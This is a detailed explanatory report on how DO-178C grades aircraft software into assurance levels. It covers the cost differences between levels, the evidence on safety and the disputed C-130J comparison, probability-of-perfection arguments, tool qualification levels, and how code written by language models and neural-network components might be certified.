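The company needed 45 people during coding and 55 during verification. Its managers had used a version of COCOMO to forecast 1,257 person-months of work over 31 months. The project took 1,780 person-months over 54 months, partly because the program turned out a fifth larger than expected. The company had built only one similar system before, which may be another reason the forecast was so far off.

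Estimating the cost ratio between levels requires records from similar projects at different levels, preferably by the same company, rather than from one project at one level.

Some certification costs have little to do with the level. Aviation Week's *What Is The Certification Tipping Point?* reports that certification had cost Rockwell Collins more than product development for the first time. It attributes this to the difficulty of getting approval in several countries and the growing number of connections between cockpit systems.

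### What engineers said about MC/DC and independence

In the late 1990s, after industry complained about the time and money that software approval took, the FAA commissioned an independent team to investigate. In *Streamlining Software Aspects of Certification*, Hayhurst, Dorsey and colleagues (1999) surveyed people at American companies who worked with DO-178B, and 300 responded. Only the roughly 60% of respondents with level A experience answered the questions on MC/DC.

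| Answer | MC/DC | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| The cost is negligible or small | 17% | 43.5% |
| The cost is substantial | 67.5% | 47% |
| The cost is nearly prohibitive | 7% | 1% |
| Without the rule, my company would spend the same or almost as much | 24% | 58.5% |
| It would spend substantially less | 61% | 27% |
| It would spend nothing | 10% | 3% |

About 74% of respondents considered the cost of MC/DC substantial or nearly prohibitive, and 48% said the same of independence. Their answers about what companies would do without the rules are more informative, because they reflect benefits as well as cost. Most respondents expected their companies to keep paying for independent checks but to cut back heavily on MC/DC.

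These are opinions, and a "substantial" cost could mean 5% of a budget to one person and 50% to another. Thirteen respondents who answered as level A specialists said they had never performed MC/DC on source or compiled code. The survey is also 27 years old. Several respondents had already found MC/DC cheaper once they had tools for it, and many asked for cheaper tools. Still, if three-quarters of the people doing level A work found one of its two extra objectives this expensive, the step from B to A was probably not "quite minor" at the time.

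The survey also supports the idea that experience matters. The more experience people had with DO-178B, the lower the costs they attributed to independence.

Inconsistent guidance from regulators added further costs without producing more evidence about the software. Of the 52 respondents who had dealt with more than one FAA certification office and rated their main one, 39 had received inconsistent guidance from different offices in the previous three years. Of those, 61% said the inconsistency had caused major additional costs.

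*Safe Software* (Wong, Demel and colleagues, 2011) reviewed safety standards from several industries and found no consensus on how to assure safety cost-effectively.

### What grading saves

A hypothetical aircraft system with 100,000 lines of code can show what DO-178C's levels save compared with requiring level A evidence for everything. In this example, 10% of the code is at level A, 15% at B, 35% at C and 40% at D, and developers work at the midpoints of Rockwell Collins's ranges.

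| Level | Lines | Person-days as graded | Person-days if all at level A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 1,333 | 1,333 |
| B | 15,000 | 1,071 | 2,000 |
| C | 35,000 | 1,273 | 4,667 |
| D | 40,000 | 899 | 5,333 |
| Total | 100,000 | 4,576 | 13,333 |

Grading saves about 8,760 person-days, or 66% of the work. At $50 an hour, that is about $3.5 million. The level A code is 10% of the program but takes 29% of the effort.

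The saving shrinks as the share at level A grows. This table keeps the other three levels in the same proportions to one another:

| Share of code at level A | Person-days | Saving compared with all at level A |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,600 | 73% |
| 10% | 4,600 | 66% |
| 25% | 6,000 | 55% |
| 50% | 8,500 | 36% |
| 75% | 10,900 | 18% |
| 100% | 13,300 | None |

A radio or a display with many minor functions may therefore gain a lot from grading, while a flight control computer gains little.

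The result doesn't depend much on using the midpoints. Grading the original mix saves 73% if every team works at the slow end of its range and 63% if every team works at the fast end. The result depends far more on whose estimate is right. With Hilderman's steps, and assuming level A costs 10% more than B, the same mix saves only about 23%.

Both calculations leave out the cost of keeping the levels separate. Software at a lower level is cheaper only if it can't interfere with software at a higher level, for example by overwriting its memory or using up its processor time. If the team can't separate the 35,000 lines at level C from the level A code on the same computer, those lines need level A evidence too. That takes about 3,400 more person-days, which is nearly two-fifths of the saving.

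Discovering later that a level was too low is also expensive. Stucki estimates that bringing existing software up to a safety standard takes almost as much effort as developing it did, because the team usually has to restructure the code. At the Rockwell Collins midpoints, 10,000 lines take about 220 person-days at level D and 1,330 at level A, so a team that had to redo level D code at level A could spend about 1,550 in total. A company that isn't sure which level it needs might reasonably choose the higher one, especially for a small piece of code.

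The productivity ranges are from 2009 and the Brazilian project ended in 2017, so these figures don't show how AI models that write code have affected costs. If such models save only the time spent writing code, they could widen the relative cost gap between levels. Suppose a developer writes 200 lines a day when doing nothing else, the middle of the range Ganssle hears from developers. Writing then accounts for about 22% of the work at level D but only 4% at level A. If writing took no time, level A would cost more than seven times as much per line as level D, up from six. Level A would become much cheaper only if AI also took over a large part of the reviewing and testing, and regulators accepted the results.

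## Does a higher level make software safer?

A higher level is worth its cost only if it makes dangerous faults rarer. Aircraft software has a good safety record overall, but that doesn't show whether level A software has fewer dangerous faults than it would have had at level B or C. There is very little evidence about the effect of the levels, and the best-known comparison has serious problems.

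### The service record

Defenders of DO-178C often point out that no coding error in certified software has caused a fatal airline accident. In 2011, before the 737 MAX crashes, Rushby made the broader claim that nobody had attributed any crash in passenger service to software error. The MCAS software on the 737 MAX behaved as its requirements specified, so the narrower claim about coding errors still seems to hold. But that claim doesn't cover mistakes in the requirements, which contributed to 346 deaths in the 737 MAX crashes.

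Less serious events show a similar pattern. Rushby concluded from incident reports and anecdotal evidence that essentially all failures of flight software came from flawed requirements and none from programming errors. During one takeoff, false signals that the thrust reversers had unlatched caused an aircraft to retract its leading-edge slats, which provide extra lift at low speed.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigated two of the best-documented in-flight upsets. In August 2005, a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 pitched up after leaving Perth and climbed about 3,000 feet while losing speed, but nobody was hurt. The ATSB found that when an accelerometer failed, the software started using another one that had failed four years earlier.

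In October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 pitched down twice off Western Australia. One of its three air-data units had been sending bursts of false angle-of-attack readings. The flight control computers could filter out most such errors, but not two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. The ATSB found that at least 119 people were injured, 12 seriously. It knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. One event in 28 million hours is within the limit for a hazardous failure condition (10⁻⁷ per hour) but about 36 times the limit for a catastrophic one. A single event gives only a rough estimate of the rate, however.

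Software has also prevented many accidents. Rushby credits much of the recent improvement in safety to systems that warn pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. Such crashes used to cause half of all aviation deaths, and the newer warning systems would be impossible without software.

### The A320 software withdrawn in 2025

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230, an Airbus A320, was cruising from Cancún to Newark when its nose dropped without a command. The autopilot corrected the problem after four or five seconds, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French accident investigation bureau, BEA. The aircraft lost about 100 feet and 22 people received minor injuries, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, which summarizes the American investigators' preliminary report.

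The BEA notice suggests that the drop probably happened as control switched between two elevator aileron computers, which move the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls need. *Single Event Upset*, from SIDC, a Belgian centre that monitors the Sun, says that a high-energy particle had most likely flipped a bit in the computer and that about 6,000 aircraft were recalled.

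A particle strike is a random hardware event, but the software affects how well the computer handles it. EASA says the weakness was "introduced by a software update". Airlines had to replace the affected version, L104, with L103+ or modify the computer before the next passenger flight. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2026-0134* (2026), which updated the original emergency order, says that in the worst case the elevator could move far enough to overload the aircraft's structure. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) adds that this could lead to "loss of continued safe flight and landing", which is how regulators define a catastrophic failure condition. The FAA estimated that about 550 of the 2,007 American aircraft covered might need the change, at three hours' work each.

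This incident does not contradict the statement about fatal coding errors. Nobody died, and in its directive EASA lists the computer's malfunction only as a possible contributing factor, without identifying whether the flaw was in the requirements or the code. But the regulators had approved a new version of flight-control software that was apparently less safe than the old one, in a computer where a fault could be catastrophic, and they found out because passengers were hurt.

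### Why a good record can't isolate the effect of the levels

Suppose airliners had flown a billion hours without a fatal accident caused by a coding error. The calculation used for a failure-free test would then give 99% confidence that such accidents happen fewer than 4.6 times per billion hours, averaged over all those aircraft. That would be an impressive result for all the software on an aircraft combined.

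The rate at which coding errors kill people would understate how often software fails, because a second computer, a monitor or a pilot can often prevent an accident. Rushby thought that recent aircraft software might fail about once every 10 million hours, or more often, because the aircraft types involved in the known incidents had flown far less than a billion hours.

The record also reflects everything else the industry does. Rushby lists several other possible explanations for it:

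- Investigators study every accident and incident, and later standards use what they learn.
- Airliners are all fairly similar and change slowly, so one standard can fit them all.
- Few companies make these systems, and most have long experience and a strong safety culture.
- Aircraft manufacturers work closely with their suppliers, which makes it less likely that a problem between two systems goes unnoticed.
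- Engineers who know the system well check compliance throughout the project on the FAA's behalf.

If these are the main reasons, the record could get worse even if DO-178C stays the same. Rushby already worried in 2011 that companies were outsourcing software to places without the same safety culture, and that manufacturers were supervising suppliers less closely.

Counting accidents by level would not show whether a higher level makes software safer. Software is assigned level A because its failure could be catastrophic, so if engineers assign levels correctly, any crash that software causes will involve level A software or a combination of failures. The count would therefore make level A look like the most dangerous level and level D look perfectly safe. A useful comparison would have to count faults in the software itself, and companies rarely publish those figures.

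### Comparing level A with level B

The closest thing to such a comparison is a British assessment of military avionics. German (2003), in *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned*, reported on programs of 3,000 to 300,000 lines that controlled systems such as engines, fuel and anti-skid brakes. He led a group at the defence company QinetiQ that advised the UK Ministry of Defence. The analysts used static analysis, which examines code without running it, to look for code that could never run and variables that the program might read before setting them. They also worked out what some parts of the code would calculate and compared this with the specification.

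German reported "no discernible difference" between level A and level B code, although level A requires MC/DC and level B does not. He argued from this that even the most extensive testing does not remove the faults that static analysis finds. *SPARK*, a brochure from Praxis Critical Systems, which helped develop the aircraft's software, describes the same result as no statistically significant difference. It adds that the analysts found significant safety-critical errors in code already certified at level A.

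German gives no fault rates for the two levels, only for programming languages:

| Language | Anomalies per 1,000 lines, average | Worst program |
|---|---|---|
| C | 26–167 | 500 |
| Pascal | 50 | 167 |
| Ada | 25 | 50 |
| SPARK | 4 | Not given |

SPARK is a restricted form of Ada that makes it easier for tools to prove properties of a program. About 1% of the anomalies had safety implications.

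#### The objection from one of the analysts

Dewi Daniels led one of the teams that did the analysis, at Lloyd's Register, and identifies the aircraft as the C-130J Hercules, a Lockheed transport. He disputed German's conclusion in *Thorough Test Suite?* (Daniels, 2019), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers. He recalled that most of the software had not yet been through DO-178B verification, because time pressure had led the analysts to examine it before its developers had tested it.

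The worst figure in German's table, one anomaly for every two lines of code, comes from a program that failed certification. Daniels had analysed it personally and found that its design did not match its requirements and its code did not match its design. He was told that the supplier had never made safety-critical software and had used a single contractor to write the program. The engineer responsible for checking compliance rejected it, and Lockheed bought a replacement from another company.

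The analysts also counted everything they found, from possible causes of a catastrophe to spelling mistakes in documents. They examined only levels A and B because examining the rest would have cost too much, so the study has no results for levels C and D.

Praxis says the analysis followed certification, while Daniels remembers it taking place during development, in about 1996, though he allows that some of the software may already have completed verification. Before the UK received its first aircraft, Granville and Harrison (1998) were already describing what they had learned from the assessment. This fits Daniels's account better but doesn't settle the question. Daniels was writing more than 20 years later, but he had done the work himself. Praxis had a commercial interest in the result because it sold SPARK and its analysis tools.

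German also reports that the analysts found surprising amounts of dead code at both levels. Coverage analysis should reveal code that no test exercises, so either the developers did this analysis badly or they had not done it yet.

#### How much the result can show

If Daniels is right, the study had little chance of finding a difference between level A and level B code. Level A adds two objectives and 12 independent checks to level B, all in verification, so before that stage the developers would have treated code at both levels in much the same way.

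Even on finished software, the comparison might have missed a worthwhile improvement. Suppose the analysts had examined 300,000 lines of Ada, half at each level, and found 25 anomalies per 1,000 lines. Of those 7,500 anomalies, about 75 would have safety implications. If level A had a third fewer of these than level B, they would expect to find about 30 at level A and 45 at level B. That difference of 15 would have a standard deviation of about 9 from chance alone, so they would probably have reported no significant difference. Comparing all 7,500 anomalies would be much more precise, but most of them would have no safety implications.

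A small difference between levels A and B would not be surprising, because MC/DC found only a few more faults than decision coverage in the experiments on flight guidance software. The difference between levels D and C should be easier to detect, because level C adds 36 objectives, including reviews of the source code.

The differences between languages are much larger, and Daniels accepts their ranking. The SPARK program had about a sixth as many anomalies as the average Ada program. But there was only one SPARK program, and its developers had also written a formal specification of what it should do, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the language, the specification or the team. Still, how a team builds its software could easily matter more than the step from level B to level A.

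### The missing reasons

Without good data, a convincing reason for each requirement might still justify the levels. Holloway and Graydon looked for those reasons when they rewrote DO-178C as an assurance case. In many instances, neither DO-178C nor its official supporting document, DO-248C, explained why a set of objectives was enough to support a conclusion. Holloway and Graydon had decided not to guess, so they could only write that meeting the objectives was sufficient because DO-178C treats it as sufficient.

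Level D sets three objectives for reviewing the high-level requirements, and level C adds three more. If the first three are enough to show that the requirements are satisfactory, it is unclear why level C needs the others. Presumably level C requires more confidence, but DO-178C doesn't explain how much more, or why these three additions provide it.

The committee that wrote DO-178C tried to produce a full rationale. According to Holloway and Graydon, its members generally agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary but often disagreed about why. They disagreed even more about why objectives belonged to particular levels. This is a serious gap in the case for grading, because the levels differ by the objectives assigned to them.

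The missing reasons also cause practical problems. A company may replace a required method with another that serves the same purpose, but it first has to know the purpose. Rushby gives three possible purposes for MC/DC: to make testing thorough, to force the team to write very detailed requirements, or to expose code that should never run. A new method might test the program just as thoroughly without serving the other two purposes.

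#### Critics and defenders

*Software for Dependable Systems*, a 2007 report by a committee of the US National Academies, argued more broadly that following a good process is not enough to show that software is dependable. It said developers should state explicitly what they claim about a system and provide direct evidence for it. An expert quoted in *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (Ferreira, Kästner and colleagues, 2019) called belief in the effectiveness of DO-178C and similar standards "superstition, not science or engineering".

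Some of the critics' evidence was weaker than it looked. Martyn Thomas, who co-edited the National Academies report, told Daniels in 2019 that if the C-130J data was as poor as Daniels described, German's article was grossly misleading and had "certainly misled me". But the committee's main argument doesn't depend on the C-130J. It is that a team can follow every step and still produce poor software, so someone has to examine the software too.

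Holloway and Graydon defend DO-178C against the complaint that it checks whether software is correct rather than whether it is safe. If the requirements already include everything needed for safety, software that meets them will be safe. They think some critics overlooked this because DO-178C's dependence on a separate safety process is not obvious.

Another defence is that a standard can contain useful experience even if nobody has written down the reasons. Rushby thinks a standard of this kind sets a solid minimum, and that systems built to it are very likely to be safe enough. This is plausible, and "superstition" is too strong a word for a standard that requires people to review code and run tests. But this defence is a better argument for having DO-178C than for dividing it into levels. A committee can learn from experience that reviews find mistakes, but it is much harder to learn that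 a particular review is worth doing at level B and not at level D, especially when hardly anyone publishes fault rates by level.

### The probability that software has no faults

The best theoretical case for the levels starts from the idea that more evidence of correctness makes it more likely that the software has no dangerous faults at all. Rushby credits the idea to Antonia Bertolino and Lorenzo Strigini, and to Bev Littlewood.

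Some researchers call software "perfect" if it will never cause a safety failure, however long it runs. This is stricter than correctness, because perfect software must meet the requirements it should have had, not just the ones written down. If someone wrote down the wrong threshold for a cabin horn, software that sounds the horn at 14,000 feet may be correct, but it isn't perfect.

Let q be the probability that a program is imperfect, and let f be the probability that an imperfect program fails on a randomly chosen demand, which is an occasion when it has to act. A perfect program never fails, so

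P(failure on one demand) = q × f.

To survive n demands, the program must either be perfect or be imperfect and happen not to fail. If f is the same on every demand and the demands are independent, then

P(no failure in n demands) = (1 − q) + q(1 − f)ⁿ.

The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the first stays the same, so the program's probability of never failing can't fall below 1 − q, however long it runs.

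Suppose that a program built at a higher level has a 0.1% chance of being imperfect, and one built at a lower level has a 5% chance. If either is imperfect, it fails on one demand in 10,000. These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured q for any level. The table gives the probability of at least one failure:

| Demands | Higher level (q = 0.1%) | Lower level (q = 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.5% |
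| 10,000 | 0.06% | 3.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

A program that certainly had a fault would have to fail only about once in a billion demands to do as well as the higher-level program over a million demands. Testing can't demonstrate a rate that low. But it may be reasonable to be 99.9% confident that a small, carefully checked program has no dangerous fault, which would explain how more evidence of correctness could lead to fewer failures.

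#### Combining assurance with testing

Nuclear and aviation regulators rely on different parts of the formula. According to Rushby, nuclear regulators assume that the software is imperfect (q = 1) and require enough random testing to show that f is below about 10⁻³. If they accepted evidence that q was below 10⁻¹, showing that f was below 10⁻² would give the same overall figure with much less testing. Aviation authorities in effect assume that imperfect software will fail (f = 1), so all the assurance has to come from a low q.

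Taken literally, a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ would then require a q of about 10⁻⁹, and Rushby doubts that level A achieves anything like this. He instead uses his estimate of the actual failure rate, 10⁻⁷. Manufacturers test their systems and aircraft extensively, although they claim no credit for this under DO-178B, and Rushby thinks this testing could plausibly keep f below 10⁻³. Level A would then only need to achieve a q of about 10⁻⁴. This estimate is rough and mixes failures per hour with failures per demand, but a 1 in 10,000 chance of a dangerous fault is far easier to believe than 1 in a billion.

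Testing can also lower q. If the lower-level program in the table handles 10,000 demands without failing, the probability that it is imperfect falls from 5% to about 1.9%, and after 50,000 it is below 0.04%. But if a fault would cause only one failure in 100 million demands, the same tests would leave the probability almost unchanged at 5%. Confidence that a program has no rare faults therefore has to come mainly from other evidence.

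The theory also helps explain why a simple monitor can be so valuable. Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests that engineers should not multiply the failure rates of two programs, because both may fail on the same difficult inputs. But a perfect monitor doesn't fail on any input, so engineers can instead multiply one program's failure rate by the probability that the monitor is imperfect. Suppose the software commanding an elevator gives a wrong command on one flight in 10,000, and the monitor has one chance in 1,000 of being imperfect. Even if an imperfect monitor misses every wrong command, the probability of an undetected wrong command on a given flight is at most 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³, or one in 10 million. The monitor could still disconnect a healthy computer by mistake, so engineers have to assess that risk separately.

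#### What the theory leaves open

The main difficulty is estimating q. Nobody can directly observe that a program is perfect, and past success builds confidence slowly. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, if a method has produced n perfect programs in a row, the probability that the next one is perfect is (n + 1)/(n + 2). An observer with no other information would therefore need about 1,000 perfect programs in a row to be 99.9% confident in the next one.

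The theory also can't show that each level reduces q by a useful amount. A program can be imperfect because of its requirements or because of its code, and most of what the higher levels add concerns whether the program matches its requirements. Suppose there is a 3% chance that the system requirements contain a dangerous mistake and a 2% chance that the software team introduces one. The program then has a 4.9% chance of being imperfect. If a higher level cuts the team's share from 2% to 0.1%, the total falls only to 3.1%. Rushby found that nearly all known failures came from flawed requirements, which suggests that the real situation may be close to this example. His finding could also mean that DO-178C prevents coding errors so well that mostly requirements errors are left.

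Rushby suggests analysing requirements with mathematical tools before anyone writes the software, and using monitors that check during flight whether the aircraft's safety requirements are met. A monitor that checks only the software's own requirements would miss a mistake in them.

### The Overarching Properties

The FAA has explored an alternative that would replace the long list of objectives with three general properties, called the Overarching Properties. A company would have to show that its product has all three:

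- **Intent:** the written description of what the product should do is correct and complete compared with what people actually need it to do.
- **Correctness:** the product does what the description says, under the conditions it can be expected to meet.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the description doesn't call for has no unacceptable effect on safety.

The cabin horn's software could violate any of these properties. Specifying a threshold of 14,000 feet instead of 10,000 would violate intent. Code that waits for fifty readings instead of the specified five would violate correctness. An undocumented line that silences the horn after a minute would violate innocuity.

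The biggest gap in DO-178C is that it takes the system requirements as given, and the first property addresses this. A company would also have to explain why its evidence is sufficient, so it could no longer rely on reasons nobody had written down. But it could choose methods that suit its product.

The disadvantage is that somebody has to judge each company's argument, and a bad argument can go unnoticed in a long document. Rushby mentions the British Nimrod, a military aircraft that crashed in 2006. An independent review later found its safety case (an assurance case about safety) worthless. DO-178C's fixed list at least makes it fairly easy to notice that a team has skipped a review. The three properties also don't specify how much evidence a catastrophic failure condition needs compared with a minor one, so companies and regulators would still need some form of grading.

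In January 2018, Holloway and Graydon described the properties as an initial draft that might eventually become the basis of a separate, optional route to approval. The properties have not replaced DO-178C, which RTCA and EUROCAE are still extending. The FAA's circular already lets a company propose another means of compliance, but the company would have to persuade the regulator without DO-178C's long record of past approvals.

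## How are tools and machine-learning components graded?

DO-178C also grades some of the tools that teams use to develop and check aircraft software. A faulty tool for generating code, running tests or measuring coverage can introduce a fault into that software or let one go undetected. If a tool replaces or reduces a step that DO-178C requires, and nobody verifies the tool's output, the team has to qualify the tool. This means showing that it gives at least as much confidence as the work it replaces. Section 12.2 of DO-178C sets the grade, and a companion document, DO-330, lists the objectives for each grade.

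### How a tool gets its grade

The grade, called a tool qualification level (TQL), depends on the level of the airborne software and on what an error in the tool could do. TQL-1 is the strictest. EASA gives the same grades in its guidance on DO-178C:

| What an error in the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a fault, because the tool's output becomes part of the airborne software (criterion 1) | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
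| Miss a fault, when the team also uses the tool's result to drop or reduce other work (criterion 2) | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss a fault, when the team relies on the tool only for the check it automates (criterion 3) | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Tools that write code are graded much more strictly than tools that check it, because they can introduce a fault into a program that would otherwise have had none. A checking tool does harm only if it misses an existing fault that no later check catches.

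DO-178B treated all checking tools alike. In *DO-330/ED-215*, a guide to the new rules, Pothon (2013) explains why DO-178C added a stricter class. DO-178C relies on several checks in a row, each of which catches some errors, so dropping one because of a tool's result can let more errors through. Suppose a code analyser misses 10% of faults and the later tests miss 20% of those, so that together they miss 2%. If the team drops the tests because the analyser found nothing, it relies on the analyser alone, and 10% of the faults get through.

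The evidence for each grade builds up much as it does for airborne software, as Holloway and Graydon found when they rewrote DO-330 as an assurance case:

| Grade | Main additions |
|---|---|
| TQL-5 | The user writes down what the tool must do, installs it correctly and shows that it does it |
| TQL-4 | Requirements for the tool itself, and tests against them |
| TQL-3 | Low-level requirements, reviews of the tool's source code, and statement coverage |
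| TQL-2 | Decision coverage, and independence for 16 objectives |
| TQL-1 | More independence and more demanding tests |

A team can reach TQL-5 without any information from the tool's developer, so it is practical to qualify commercial products. At TQL-4 and stricter levels, someone needs to know how the tool works. At every level, the qualification applies only to a stated use on a particular project.

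### A code generator and a test checker

Suppose the software that moves the elevator is level A. The engineers describe its behaviour in a detailed diagram, or model, and a code generator turns the model into source code. The generator could insert a fault, so it needs TQL-1 if the team wants to use its output without checking it.

According to Pothon, qualifying a code generator takes about as much effort as developing airborne software. In return, the team can skip most reviews of the source code. It still has to check how long the program takes to run and how much memory it uses, and confirm that the generator processed every input file. Under some conditions, the team can also run tests on a representative set of models once, during qualification, instead of repeating tests for each version of the software. But qualification covers only the translation from model to code, so an error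 in the model, such as moving the elevator the wrong way, will also be in the code.

A team that doesn't want this expense can leave the generator unqualified and check its code as though a person had written it, or use a qualified tool to check the generator's output. Like the monitor on the elevator computer, the checking tool can miss an error if both tools make the same mistake. Pothon lists ways to reduce that risk, such as separate development teams and different technical approaches. The team also has to consider any software libraries the two tools share, and show that the checking tool covers every objective that applies to the generated code.

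The test checker compares the elevator program's outputs with the expected values and reports which tests passed. It can't change the program, so its worst possible error is reporting a pass for a test that failed. If the team relies on it only for that comparison, it needs TQL-5, even though the elevator program is level A.

Suppose the same tool can also prove from the source code that no calculation will produce a number too large for the computer to store. If the proof replaces only a reviewer's check for such errors, TQL-5 is still enough. If the team also drops the tests that feed in extreme values, the tool needs TQL-4. A team that can't get the extra evidence for TQL-4 may still use the tool at TQL-5, but has to keep the tests. Pothon suggests that the team could later use its records to argue for TQL-4, if those tests never found anything the tool had missed.

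Published accounts differ on which level coverage tools need. Zaeske, Albini and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Modified Condition/Decision Coverage of Rust*, put a tool that measures MC/DC in the stricter class for checking tools and conclude that it needs TQL-4. But they quote the rule incompletely. In the fuller text that Holloway and Graydon reproduce, the stricter class is for tools whose output justifies dropping verification "other than that automated by the tool", or dropping development work. A tool that only measures coverage doesn't do this, so TQL-5 should be enough. It would need TQL-4 if the team used the coverage figures to justify skipping, say, a code review.

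### Code and tests written by a language model

An AI language model that writes avionics code is a tool that could insert a fault. If the team verifies everything the model writes, it doesn't have to qualify the model, because it isn't relying on the model to be right. Compilers could also insert faults, and teams already handle this by testing the compiled program instead of qualifying the compiler.

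In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) said that an AI-based tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. It said that an organisation that relies on the output in safety-related work without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This is a general approach and not yet a detailed rule. Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, lists trustworthy AI tools as a separate part of the agency's work for 2024 to 2027. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a set of workshop slides from a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, mentions a draft international standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

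At level A, using an unqualified model to write code saves little work, because writing code is only about 4% of the total by the rough estimate in the discussion of costs. Most of the possible savings are in the checks, and a team has to qualify any model it uses to do them.

At level D, DO-178C doesn't require anyone to read the source code. An engineer could meet every objective for the code by having a model write the cabin horn's program and then testing it against the high-level requirements. The same engineer could also write the tests, since those objectives don't require independence. It isn't clear that EASA would call this full and independent verification, so a team planning to do it should probably ask the agency first.

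A model that writes tests may also need qualification. At levels A to C, someone must confirm that the test procedures are correct, and the model needs no qualification if a person does this thoroughly. Otherwise, the model resembles one of Pothon's examples, a tool that turns test cases into test procedures and needs only TQL-5.

But even TQL-5 would be hard for a language model to meet. The team would have to write down exactly what the model must do and show that the model does it. One way to show this would be to check a random sample of its work. To be 99% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 of its test procedures is wrong, the team would need to check about 4,600 of them and find no mistakes. For many projects, it would be easier to review every procedure. The sample would also be weak evidence about the model's work on a new project with different requirements.

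The team must also identify and keep the exact version of the tool. It can do this with a model that runs on its own computers, but with an online service it would depend on the supplier to keep the same version available and would have to assess the model again after any change.

DO-178C lets a tool provide independence, so a second model could in principle review the first one's code, but it would need qualification and should not be a copy of the first. A language model looks very far from meeting TQL-1, the level that would let a team use the code it writes without reviewing it. TQL-1 requires low-level requirements that the tool's own code can be checked against, and a language model's behaviour comes from training on data.

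### Why neural networks fit the objectives badly

Neural networks in aircraft software raise the same difficulty. A network calculates its output from its inputs and a large set of numbers called weights, which a training program adjusts until the outputs match a set of examples. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) identifies where this conflicts with DO-178C.

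One conflict is over requirements. In ordinary software, engineers break each high-level requirement into low-level requirements, and a reviewer can trace each piece of code to one of them. A neural network that looks for debris on a runway might have a high-level requirement to detect objects above a certain size, but nobody writes a low-level requirement for each weight or can look at a weight and explain which part of the task it performs.

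Coverage is another problem. A very small part of a network might look like this:

    sum := w1 * x1 + w2 * x2 + b;

The inputs are x1 and x2, and training determines the values of w1, w2 and b. Every input runs this line. If training set w1 to −0.8 instead of the correct 0.8, the network might behave completely differently, but the coverage report would be the same. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single randomly chosen input achieved 100% code coverage. Coverage analysis can expose an undocumented line like the one that silenced the cabin horn, but not unwanted behaviour in a network, because that behaviour has no line of its own.

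Treating the weights as a settings file doesn't help, because DO-178C would then require the team to verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this practical for a small table of settings but impossible for a large network.

### The argument that a network can meet level D

Dmitriev and colleagues argue that a neural network can still meet every objective at level D. They assume that training finishes before the aircraft flies and the weights never change afterwards. Engineers train the network as part of designing the system, then give the finished network to the software team.

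The argument borrows from DO-178C's supplement on model-based development. The written requirements that guided training count as the high-level requirements, and the trained network takes the place of the low-level ones. Level D has no objectives for checking low-level requirements or structural coverage. The team can review the written requirements and test the compiled program against them in the usual way, so neither conflict prevents compliance.

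This is a convincing reading of DO-178C, but it works because level D requires so little evidence about the inside of a program. It doesn't show that the tests would find a network's mistakes. A few pictures of debris could cover the requirement to detect it, even if the network misses debris on wet runways or at dusk. That may be tolerable at level D, where a failure would only slightly reduce the safety margin. At level C, the team would have to show that the low-level requirements are accurate and traceable, and Dmitriev and colleagues had no solution for this.

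The FAA has since agreed to a similar use in practice. Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, developed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots, replacing a calculation that needed much more computing power. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes the project; Cofer works for Collins. The company deliberately chose a level D function that only gives advice. It sent the FAA a description of the network, the conditions it was meant for, its training data and its test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how this evidence could show compliance, and recorded the agreement in a document for that project.

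### Which levels regulators are ready to accept

| Source | Position on machine learning |
|---|---|
| EASA's concept paper, second issue (March 2024) | Not at level A or B, at least initially |
| Joint SAE and EUROCAE standard, first issue (unpublished as of June 2026) | Levels C and D only |
| FAA roadmap (2024) | Start with less critical uses, such as advice at level D |

EASA has written the most guidance on machine-learning components. Its concept papers introduce "learning assurance", planned work to find and correct errors in how a system learns from data. Developers must show that their data represents the conditions in which the aircraft will operate, test the network on separate data, and estimate how well it will perform on new inputs. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA also refuses to lower a network's assurance level just because the network is a small part of a larger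 system.

EASA's AI levels are separate from software levels. They measure how much a system does on its own, rather than how much harm a fault could do, and run from systems that assist people to ones that can operate with little or no human involvement.

In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reports that the specifications cover learning from labelled and unlabelled data, and that EASA will add generative AI later. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would connect the specifications to the rules for each part of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its concept paper for comment. The proposed issue adds systems with more autonomy and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

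The joint SAE and EUROCAE standard, ARP6983/ED-324, could eventually do for machine learning what DO-178C does for ordinary software. It adds a stage between designing the system and writing the software, in which the team manages the data, trains the network and verifies it. DO-178C still applies when programmers turn the finished network into airborne code. The team must also check that the network behaves the same on the aircraft's computer as it did on the much more powerful machines used for training.

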